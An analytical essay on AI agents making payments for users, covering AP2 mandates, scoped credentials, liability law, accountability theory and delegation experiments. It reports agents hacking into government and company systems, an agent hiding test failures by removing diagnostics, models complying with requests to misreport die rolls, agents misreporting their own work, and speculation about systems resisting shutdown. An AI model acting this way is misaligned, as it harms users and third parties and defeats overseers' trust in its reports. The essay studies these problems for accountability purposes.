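If a contract can bind a user who never saw it, it matters what she can prove she authorised. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* predicts that payment disputes will increasingly depend on such proof. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for the messages that agents, shops and payment companies exchange, is designed to provide it. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. Version 0.2 added purchases made when the user is not present, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

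AP2 relies on *digital signatures*, which show that the holder of a particular secret key approved a document and that nobody has altered it since. It also uses *hashes*. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and even a tiny change to the document produces a different code. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis, describes how the documents fit together, and Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol AP2* sets out the order of events. Applied to the care home, a purchase would go roughly like this:

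1. Before her hike, the woman states her conditions: a single room, and a deposit of at most 2,000 euros. A trusted screen displays them, and she signs. This is an *open mandate*, because it does not yet name a home. (Older descriptions call it an intent mandate.)
2. The agent searches until it finds an offer that appears to meet the conditions.
3. The home sends a checkout document listing what it offers and the price, and signs it.
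4. The agent produces two *closed mandates* on her behalf. The checkout mandate shows the home that she authorised the purchase, and the payment mandate authorises the payment. Both contain the hash of the home's signed document, so neither will match a different offer.
5. The protocol ties each closed mandate to the open mandate that she signed.
6. A company called the credential provider checks the payment mandate. It issues a payment credential that is valid only within set limits.
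7. The payment goes through, and the woman receives a confirmation. If there is a dispute, the mandates and receipts serve as evidence.

If every party follows these steps, the record is strong evidence that the woman approved certain conditions, the home offered certain terms, and this payment was for that offer. In the shirt dispute, no record connected the charge to the task, and AP2 would supply one. A mandate that covered only searching would also give the agent no valid basis for paying.

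Two Google executives go further, writing in a passage quoted in IBM's *AI gets a wallet* that the sequence "answers the critical questions of authorization and authenticity". AP2's documentation defines authenticity as whether an agent's request accurately reflects what the user truly wants, which signatures cannot establish. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants' websites are for agents, points out that the mechanisms are good evidence for the facts they sign but do not show that the purchase matched the person's request. They also work only where the merchant has adopted them.

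How much the record helps the woman depends on what went wrong. If the agent paid 2,500 euros, the record shows a breach, and the credential provider should have refused the payment. If she had added her condition about the brother, the record would contain it, but somebody would still have to work out the driving time, which isn't a payment company's job. "Clearly best" is even harder to verify, because people may disagree on how to check it.

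A signed mandate would be most awkward in the case that actually occurred, where the condition about her brother was left out. Her signature would be proof that the agent did everything she asked, which would help the home and the provider more than her. She would have had a real chance to notice the omission when the screen showed her the conditions, but people in a hurry to leave do not read such screens very carefully.

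### Credentials that run out

A signed mandate records what the user authorised, while a credential determines what the agent can do. Designers can bring the two closer together by giving the agent a credential that covers only the task, expires when the task should be over, and stops working if the user cancels it. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST wants to apply two established computer security ideas to agents: *least privilege*, which means giving a program no more access than its task requires, and *just-in-time credentials*, which are issued only when the program needs them.

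*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each agent's actions to a responsible human through limited authorisation of this kind. It lists three ways an agent can exceed that authorisation: using a permission it was never granted, spending beyond its budget, and continuing after its time is up. Software can check for all three. For the shirt, the *Fortune* article suggests limiting the agent to 15 minutes of searching and barring it from making a purchase or passing purchasing power to another agent.

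The last of these limits matters because an agent that starts a sub-agent has to give it some access. The easiest way is to share the lead agent's own credential. The sub-agent can then do everything the lead agent can, and outside services may be unable to tell which of them acted. A safer way is to derive a new credential that can only be narrower than the first:

- its scope lies within the lead agent's scope
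- it expires no later than the lead agent's credential
- whatever it spends counts against the same budget

The third condition is easy to get wrong. If each of the four sub-agents had its own limit of 2,000 euros, together they could spend 8,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. They need to share a single running total. The woman's sub-agents didn't need a budget anyway, since their job was to read about care homes.

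Cancelling access must also cancel every derived credential. A cancelled credential stops working at once if the service checks with the issuer each time, but it may keep working until it expires if the service checks only the signature and expiry date, which is a good reason to keep its lifetime short. Vogel cites a *TechCrunch* report that one tester of Instinct received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account.

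A proposed US law would turn some of this into legal duties. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, concerns agents that act for users on large online platforms. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, describes an earlier discussion draft that would have given these agents limited, revocable authority and legal duties of loyalty to their users. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, the draft also barred a provider from handing authority to other agents without the user's specific consent. "Other agents" could be read to include every sub-agent. A provider would then have to ask the woman before her agent divided up a web search, which would protect her from very little. Requiring consent only when the new agent can spend, send or delete would be more sensible.

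All these limits apply to permission and can only approximate the mandate. A credential restricted to one care-home deposit of at most 2,000 euros before eight in the evening is about as narrow as anyone could ask for, but it would still have allowed the payment to this home.

### Who bears the loss in late 2026

In the United States, the answer depends first on how the agent paid. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* describes three sets of rules:

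- **Debit cards and other transfers from a consumer's account.** If the consumer gave an agent her credentials, the law presumes that she authorised the transfer, even if the agent exceeded her intentions. She bears the loss unless she had told the bank that the agent no longer had access.
- **Credit cards.** A payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that went too far. But a consumer can dispute a purchase that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If she succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss.
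- **Wire transfers and commercial payments.** If the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if she never authorised it.

Banks are therefore fairly safe, and credit-card users are better off than debit-card users. None of this settles a dispute between a user and the company that provides her agent. Visa now requires agent providers to register, verify users' instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions and keep records. Compliance protects a provider from Visa's fines, but a user can still claim that the provider broke its contract with her or exceeded the authority she gave.

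American Express plans to go further and protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, if the agent is registered and has sent Amex the customer's authenticated instructions, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). In October 2026, the system for recording instructions still had no live users. Amex also warns that it may not pay if the instruction is subjective, and one of its examples is the word "best", which the woman's request depended on. The exclusion is understandable, because an insurer cannot easily establish that a home was not the best one, but it leaves out the requests that give an agent the most discretion.

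Dickinson Wright reports, however, that one large AI company's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Consumer terms may differ. In the EU, an unfair standard term does not bind a consumer, and in the UK, a company that sells a service to a consumer cannot use its terms to exclude its duty to use reasonable care and skill. A provider that had the condition about the brother on file and ignored it might well have breached that duty. No court appears to have decided such a case.

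Vogel notes that a company in California can no longer escape civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A claimant still has to prove the rest of her case. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that a former Federal Trade Commission official said at a discussion in October that negligence generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The injury requirement is a problem here because courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence when the only loss is money.

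The bill that has attracted the most attention would not help the woman, because it deals with hacking, and an agent that pays for the wrong care home has not hacked anything. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the federal anti-hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable safeguards.

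The bill is also some way from becoming law. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it. On 18 November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it among the proposals that might shape the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

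The woman's deposit was in euros, so EU law may be more relevant. Under the second Payment Services Directive of 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with her bank. If she denies having consented, a record that her card details were used is not necessarily enough for the bank to prove that she did. This is more favourable to her than the US rule for debit cards. But the bank could argue that she consented by connecting the agent, or that handing over her security details was gross negligence, in which case she bears the whole loss. UK rules are similar.

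Other European protections fit the case badly. EU consumers can withdraw from most distance contracts within 14 days, but the directive granting this right excludes long-term care. The new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses. In the UK, a credit-card company can be jointly liable when a seller breaks a contract or misrepresents what it sells, but the care home has done neither.

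### The 2,000 euros

On these facts, the loss probably falls on the woman. She told the agent to reserve a place and gave it the means to pay. The home could not have known about her brother, so the reservation probably binds her. Her bank only carried out a payment she had enabled. Her best claim is against the agent's provider, for disregarding a condition it had on record. She would have to show that the condition was still available to the agent on the morning of the hike. The provider holds most of the evidence, and few people in her position would go to court over 2,000 euros.

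If she had asked only for a list of homes, she could argue under EU law that she never consented to any payment, and her bank might have to refund her. Under the US rule for debit cards, she would probably still bear the loss. If she had signed a mandate with a limit of 1,500 euros, she could point to the breach without proving what the agent remembered.

If she confirms the place on the night after her hike, she may be approving whatever the agent did without authorisation. If she learns about the 50-minute drive and keeps the room for another month, she almost certainly is. So before she confirms, she should check the distance to her brother's house and tell the home promptly if she objects. Her quickest way to get the deposit back is probably the home's cancellation policy, which a sub-agent may have read that afternoon and left out of its findings. Whether she owes her father an explanation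 is a moral question that does not depend on who loses the deposit.

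## Who must answer for what the agent did

When the woman tells her father that he has a place in a care home, he may ask why it is a 50-minute drive from his son. He can expect an answer from somebody, whoever ends up paying the deposit. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines *accountability* as a relationship in which an *actor* must explain and justify its conduct to a *forum*, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens developed this definition for European public institutions, but it fits a family well enough. The forum can be a court, a parliament or a single person.

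The obligation and the consequences can both be informal. Bovens counts both a damaged reputation and a forum's power to block or change the decision as consequences. The father can refuse to move, or stop trusting his daughter with his affairs, so their conversation meets the definition.

For Bovens, being held to account differs from supplying information because it carries the possibility of consequences. The agent's two-page report only supplies information. The agent can describe how it chose the home and answer follow-up questions, but it has no reputation or position to lose if its answers are poor. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency and control. Records can be published without anyone examining them, and a spending limit on the woman's card would have controlled the agent without requiring anyone to explain anything.

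People often confuse accountability with four related notions. Small changes to the care home case show the differences:

- **Causing** a result only requires having made a difference to it. Suppose the best home's website was down that morning, so the agent never considered it. The outage helped cause the choice, but nobody can demand an explanation from an outage.
- **Being responsible** for a choice, in the sense relevant to praise and blame, is usually taken to require control and knowledge of the relevant facts. Suppose the woman had compared three homes herself and picked one where her father was happy. She would be responsible for a good choice.
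- **Being blameworthy** requires having done wrong without a good excuse. Suppose the agent had ignored her conditions twice the month before, and she still let it pay. She would be partly to blame.
- **Being liable** means having to bear the cost in law. Suppose her brother had signed an agreement to cover any deposit. He would owe 2,000 euros, although he had chosen nothing and done nothing wrong.
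- **Being accountable** is possible without fault or loss. Suppose the woman had taken every reasonable precaution and the home refunded the deposit the next morning. Her father could still ask why she let software choose where he would live.

When an organisation does something wrong, outsiders often cannot tell who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of *many hands*. A forum can treat the organisation as one actor, start with the person at the top, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their contribution. Bovens considers the last the fairest. The father would naturally start at the top, with his daughter. In a ministry, she could then question a subordinate who had a job to lose. But her subordinate is software, and the next party that can face consequences is the company that provides it.

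The same thing happened in a much more serious case in 2026. According to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal and then accessed three other government systems. The Australian government wanted answers from OpenAI and criticised the company for taking almost three months to report this. A parliamentary inquiry followed.

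### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that with machines like these there may be nobody to blame. The term *responsibility gap* comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. Applied to the care home, the argument goes like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody had that control or foresight when the agent paid this home.
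3. The agent cannot bear responsibility itself.
4. So nobody is responsible for the payment to this home.

Matthias supports the first premise by describing how responsibility for ordinary machines passes from maker to user. The user learns from the operating manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. For example, a user who burns down her house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. When neither the maker nor the user can predict a machine's behaviour, neither has the control that would justify holding them responsible.

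Matthias illustrates the second premise with a vehicle on Mars. A technician on Earth steers it through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician. If the vehicle steers itself instead, the programmer also has an excuse, because the software relied on what it had learned from the ground it had already crossed on Mars. Matthias adds that an agent may act beyond its creator's "observation horizon". The creator then learns of a fault too late to intervene, as the woman did on her hike.

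The comparison with this vehicle largely holds, because no programmer wrote the rule the agent used to rank the homes. But unlike the vehicle, most language models do not keep learning during a task.

Matthias does not argue for the third premise, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow did in 2007, writing about autonomous weapons. Sparrow argued that only someone who can be punished can be responsible, and that a machine cannot suffer punishment. It is hard to see what punishing the woman's agent would mean, though someone could argue that a future machine could suffer punishment.

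The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias's conclusion as a matter of degree: the less people can control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for what it does. This version is more plausible, and the woman keeps some responsibility under it because she controlled a good deal before she left.

### What the user and the developer can still answer for

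**The user** chose to delegate and set the limits. Holding the user responsible on this basis means rejecting the first premise, that responsibility requires control and foresight of the particular outcome. A driver who falls asleep has no control when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drive while tired. Similarly, the woman could not foresee that her agent would pay this home, but she could foresee that an agent with her card and a vague instruction might pay the wrong one.

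Matthias might answer that we need such machines because simpler ones cannot handle the tasks. That is plausible for exploring planets, but the woman could have waited until evening to pay.

**The developer** shaped the agent's general tendencies. On this view, the second premise, that nobody had relevant control or foresight, is false. The developer knew nothing about this family, but it could measure how often its agent ignored a user's earlier conditions and then change the software or the training. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model had trouble staying within the scope of a task. Its head of safety systems told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A company that can detect this tendency before release can foresee some of the resulting harm.

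Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as a basis for responsibility. He writes that even if 97% of lifts perform close to their best, that is no guarantee against errors. He is right that an error rate does not show who was at fault in a particular case. But a developer that releases an agent knowing it breaks users' conditions in one out of 50 payments has accepted that this will happen to some users.

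A break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 supports this reply. DeBardeleben (2026) writes in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that an OpenAI agent carried out roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each step. But OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploitation, made it less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and relied on containment that failed. It would be strange to conclude that nobody was responsible because nobody had predicted the agent's exact route.

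**Someone can owe an explanation without being at fault.** This reply can accept all three premises. It denies only that being blameless frees someone from having to answer. Matthias begins with two senses of responsibility. In one, a responsible person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs. In the other, she is a fitting target of reactions such as resentment and praise. Control and foresight are plausible requirements for resentment, but less plausible ones for owing an explanation. A restaurant manager should explain to a customer why the kitchen served him nuts, even if she was out at the time.

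Together, the replies cover most of what a forum would want to know, but they leave a small gap. Suppose the woman set sensible limits, the developer tested the agent carefully, and the mistake was rare. She can explain why she used an agent, but she can explain why it chose this home over the other 59 only by repeating its reasons. She could lose her father's trust over reasons that came from the agent, which has nothing to lose if they are bad.

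Matthias notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Insurance could repay the 2,000 euros, but her father would still have no one who could defend the choice.

### Blaming the person nearest to the machine

The opposite danger is that a person takes the blame for something she could hardly have prevented. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of its human operator.

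One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators misread the situation and shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored earlier problems with the plant's filters and the control room made the fault hard to recognise.

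Elish finds a similar pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor, but not yet on this plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish argues that the public blamed the operators in both cases more than their share of control justified, though she does not claim that they acted well.

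The operators in both cases were present when the accident happened, but the woman was not. Her absence could add to her blame or reduce it, and a case that Elish uses as a contrast suggests the second. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses while indicating that it had delivered no dose. The operators could learn of the fault only from patients' reports of pain, and the blame went to the software and its manufacturer. The woman also had no sign of a problem, so it would be unfair to blame her for failing to stop the payment that afternoon.

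But unlike those operators, she had arranged to be out of reach. If she had planned to watch the agent work, but an ambulance had taken her to hospital before she could, her absence would be a good excuse. Going for a hike is a weaker one, because she chose to go.

The user's absence removes most of the blame for what she failed to notice, but makes her more answerable for the decision to leave the agent unsupervised. How much blame remains depends on what she knew about the agent and how easily she could have waited. If the agent's provider had advertised that users could safely leave it to make payments, the provider should take a larger share of the blame.

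In practice, she may get more blame than she deserves. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after an accident, before anyone has investigated the causes. When the brother calls that night, he knows that the application is in his sister's name, and he has nobody from the provider to shout at. An approval request on her phone could even make her position worse. If she had tapped "yes" on a hillside after reading two lines, there would be a record that she approved the payment, although she would have had barely more control than without the request.

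People can also blame the machine too much. DeBardeleben objects to the claim that the agent in the Hugging Face case "went rogue". On the available evidence, it was still pursuing its assigned goal, and calling it rogue distracts from the people who chose that goal and its limits.

### Do sanctions steady a human delegate?

If the woman had sent a human assistant, he would have had a selfish reason to be careful, because a bad mistake could have cost him his job. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, bases his main argument on this difference. People know that what they do now may affect what others allow them to do later, so accountability influences their decisions in advance.

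Engineers can retrain an AI system, restrict its tools or shut it down after a mistake, but the system has no career or professional standing to protect. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch *accountability asymmetry*.

He gives the example of an agent that has to fix a failed physics simulation. It could make the program finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing a diagnostic that shows a problem. Either change would hide evidence that the scientists need. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk her reputation, but the agent faces no comparable risk.

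He thinks the usual remedies do not remove the asymmetry. *Alignment*, making a system behave as people intend, can make the shortcut less likely, but it gives the agent no personal stake in the result. Legal liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but it affects the agent only through how the company sets it up.

One objection is that it is enough to hold an agent's makers and operators responsible, as we do with an autopilot, which nobody expects to fear punishment. DeBardeleben agrees in part, but points out that liability prevents harm only if the company turns it into checks and limits before the agent acts. He proposes that the process that suggests an action should never be the only one to approve and review it.

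Another objection is that future systems might care about their own survival or reputation, so penalties would work on them. DeBardeleben replies that such a system might resist being shut down, or hide its defects to keep its authority. This is a good reply, but it also weakens his comparison with people, because fear of sanctions can lead a human delegate to make better decisions but report them less fully. An assistant who fears for his job may phone before paying the deposit, but he may also leave the 50-minute drive out of his report.

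### Honest agents without sanctions

An experiment by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, allows a partial test of whether sanctions explain the difference between human and machine delegates. In the experiment's game, people saw ten die rolls and reported the results, earning one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and ten reported sixes earned 60.

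In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for a person or an AI to report die rolls. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 human agents and to language models. Both groups almost always followed honest instructions. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. About half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying.

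In a second, more realistic game, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income, which was subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, human agents complied with roughly 25 to 40% of requests to cheat fully. The models complied with about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game.

These results support DeBardeleben's view that delegating to a machine differs from delegating to a person, but not his explanation. He leaves open whether morality depends on consequences, but his argument assumes that human delegates are reliable largely because they can face sanctions. The die game had no penalty for cheating, and the human agents lost money by being honest, yet they often behaved well. Conscience, or a wish not to look dishonest, is a more likely explanation than fear of sanctions.

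The experiment also suggests that a model can become more reliable without facing any penalty. Köbis and colleagues tried adding reminders about honesty to the model's general instructions or at the end of the user's message. The most effective reminder came after the user's message and said that the model was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". With any of the other reminders, three of the four models still cheated in the die game more often than not when asked to.

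This is not very reassuring for personal agents, because nobody can write a specific prohibition for every situation in advance. These models are also old by late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. But the results show that sanctions are only one way to influence a delegate's behaviour.

### How delegating changes what people ask for

Delegation may also affect the person who gives the instructions, by letting her benefit from something she would not do herself.

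Köbis and colleagues tested this with the same die game. In their first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three ways to instruct a simple program. They could write a rule for each possible roll, choose a set of example reports for the program to learn from, or turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study with 801 people let those in the three program groups choose whether to delegate at all. Its results, for those who delegated, were very similar:

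| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose examples for the program | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute this to how explicit the person's instructions have to be. Someone who turns a dial towards profit, rather than writing "if the die shows two, report six", doesn't have to spell out the lie. She can leave the method to the machine and avoid thinking of herself as a cheat.

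The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect of the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a person choosing at random would have picked it about 14% of the time. Some participants may also have taken "maximize profit" as a legitimate goal. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people, so the difference between the methods is not only due to how they classified the settings.

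Personal agents usually receive instructions in ordinary language, and the effect was much smaller for instructions of that kind. By their own account, about 25% of the people who wrote them asked for some cheating, similar to the result for explicit rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. In the tax game, people wanted a machine to declare slightly less of their income than a human agent would (82.9% on average, compared with 85.0%).

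In another experiment, reported in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide between themselves and a recipient. Participants could involve ChatGPT in the decision, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did, and they gave the recipient significantly less. The researchers also ran a control condition in which an ordinary computer program followed the same procedure in place of ChatGPT, to isolate the effect of seeing the AI as responsible.

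Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that delegating to the AI made a selfish choice feel less wrong. This conclusion calls for some caution because people chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and those who did may have differed from the rest. Selfishness does not explain their choice well, since people with a more generous outlook were more likely to involve ChatGPT. People who thought it bore more responsibility were also more likely to involve it. They seem to have treated ChatGPT as if it could take some of the responsibility from them, which was a mistake if the argument that a machine cannot be responsible is correct.

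### From money games to a care home

The woman did not want to cheat anyone, and she had nothing to gain from a home far from her brother. Her mistake was leaving out a condition, and none of these experiments measured that kind of carelessness. They are more relevant to a different request. Suppose she tells the agent to get her father a place this week, whatever it takes. The home accepts only people who can climb stairs, and the agent falsely states on the application that he can. She would probably not have written that herself, but her instruction made that false claim more likely.

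Although the die game pays very little, Köbis and colleagues cite research in which behaviour in the game predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. It is therefore reasonable to expect that some people will use vague instructions to get dishonest results from personal agents. The size of the effect in ordinary life is unknown, and the 15% figure is not an estimate of it.

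People also delegated selfishly before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) cites an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people choosing human agents to divide money tended to pick those who gave away the least. In the paper's own experiment, delegating to artificial agents instead made people more cooperative in a game where group members must together contribute enough to a shared fund or risk losing the money they keep. One possible reason is that deciding on a strategy in advance protects people from the temptation to contribute less later.

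The games also left out most of what makes a person accountable. Participants divided small sums or reported die rolls for researchers, and no relative would question them about it later. The woman knows that her father and brother can question her, which may make her more careful about what she delegates. These studies did not test for that effect, which would require comparing people who expect such questions with people who do not.

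After doing the task themselves and also instructing human and machine agents, 74% of participants in the Köbis experiments said they would rather do it themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues suggest always giving people that option, or making it the default. This is sensible when the task is ten die rolls, but few people would choose to screen 60 care homes by hand.

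## What the user knows about what was done

The woman can explain the choice of home to her father only as far as she knows what her agent did. The agent leaves a *trace*, which is the stored record of the steps it took, and it writes a *report*, which is its own account of the work. It is tempting to call her informed because both exist, but that could mean any of four things:

1. A trace exists.
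2. She can read it.
3. She has read it.
4. She understands what mattered in it.

The agent's provider may store the record of every step on its own servers and give her no access. If she has access, the record of a search through 60 homes may run to hundreds of pages, much of it raw text from websites. Even if she reads it all, she may see the name of the home's town many times without working out how far the town is from her brother.

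Of the four, only understanding helps her when her father asks. It doesn't strictly require the other three, because an accurate two-page report could also tell her what mattered.

Reading a trace often doesn't give the user that understanding. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three tasks at once with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its steps, screenshots and summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

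Another 12 people later tried a redesigned display. They found errors faster, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. That added confidence is worrying, even though a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected with so few participants.

### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

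Researchers who study aviation and other automated systems call this kind of understanding *situation awareness*. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. The woman perceives a relevant fact when she reads the home's address. She understands it when she realises that the drive from her brother's house takes 50 minutes, which breaks her condition. She projects when she sees that he will visit less often and that she has only a few days left to cancel. If a report gives only the address, she has to do the understanding and projecting herself.

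The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people who hand a task to automation lose situation awareness and perform badly when they have to take over. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris, people who had relied on an automated adviser for a navigation task were slower to decide once it failed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes the problem to a shift from taking part to passively receiving information, and applies it to programmers who review code written by agents. These users have little to do most of the time, yet they must be alert enough to step in at important moments. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were in that position when their autopilot disconnected.

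The woman's position is easier than the pilots' in that nobody expects her to take over in seconds, and she can think about the report all evening. But she relies mainly on what the agent wrote about itself, while the pilots had instruments that engineers had designed to measure the aircraft, even though the speed sensors had iced up. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that research on trust in automation has always assumed a display that somebody designed.

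### How facts disappear on the way to the report

Before a fact on a care home's website reaches her, a sub-agent summarises the page, then the lead agent combines the four summaries and writes the report. In the system that *Context Cartography* (2026) examines, the user has no setting for how much detail the sub-agents keep.

Suppose that each step keeps a material fact, such as a deposit being non-refundable, with probability 0.9. The chance that the fact survives all three steps is:

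0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 0.73

If five such facts matter, the chance that all of them reach her is:

0.729⁵ ≈ 0.21

On average, the report includes between three and four of the five. So it will usually look well informed, although it omits something important about four times in five.

Multiplying across the steps is valid as long as each step has a 0.9 chance of keeping a fact that reaches it. Multiplying across the five facts also assumes *independence*, meaning that whether one fact survives has no bearing on whether another does. This is doubtful, because a sub-agent that concentrates on prices and inspection results may drop every contract term. If the five facts always survived or vanished as a group, the chance of all five arriving would be 0.73. A length limit has the opposite effect, because each fact the agent keeps leaves less room for the others. If the report has room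 for only four facts, the chance of all five arriving is zero.

The 0.9 is invented, but experiments confirm that repeated summarising loses a lot. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one round each, leaving the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. After eight rounds, the chain of agents had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

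Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of earlier rounds, not just the previous note and the latest round. The notes did not get longer, but the change recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. For one model, the share of a game's rules in the notes rose from 24% to 47%. Most of the loss therefore came from repeatedly summarising earlier summaries rather than from the length limit.

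Liu's agents had to discover the rules, which is harder than copying a cancellation term from a web page, so these percentages probably overstate the loss in a care-home search. But information is lost in the same way, because a lead agent that writes its report from four summaries cannot restore what the sub-agents left out unless it reopens the pages. It also has trouble judging whether the summaries are right. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) removed different parts of the messages that sub-agents sent to a lead agent, and performance fell most when the supporting observations were removed.

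Facts also get lost in the other direction, from the lead agent to its sub-agents. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) had AI systems build software by delegating parts of the work. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the lead agent never passed on a detail that its sub-agents needed. This is a lower bound, because the paper counted a detail that arrived too late as the sub-agent's mistake. The condition about the woman's brother may have been lost this way.

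### Omission, error and misreporting

An *omission* is a material fact that the report leaves out, such as the 50-minute drive. An *error* is a false statement about the world, such as a wrong monthly fee taken from a home's outdated website. *Misreporting* is a false account of the agent's own work, such as a claim to have compared 60 homes when it opened the pages of only 41.

A trace can expose misreporting, because it records which pages the agent opened. It helps much less with the wrong fee, because it contains the same wrong figure. Omissions are hard to judge because every short report has hundreds of them, and whether one matters depends on the reader. An omission can also mislead as badly as a false statement. If the report is titled "Comparison of 60 homes" and doesn't mention the 19 that the agent never opened, the woman will assume it looked at them all.

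An agent can give a false report without intending to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a false report of completion as a mismatch between the report and the trace, and explicitly does not treat it as evidence of deception. Under this definition, an agent can depart from its instructions and still report faithfully. For example, if a home's website was down and the agent used an old directory listing instead, the report is faithful as long as it discloses that.

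### What users notice and complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* looks at these problems from the user's side, drawing on 163,487 posts published in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers built a first list of failures from 120 posts, used a language model to search for missing categories, and then had a model classify the whole collection. The model found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure, and 6,623 separate instances, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories in seven groups.

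| Group of failures | Share of instances | Examples of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreported execution (10.3%) |
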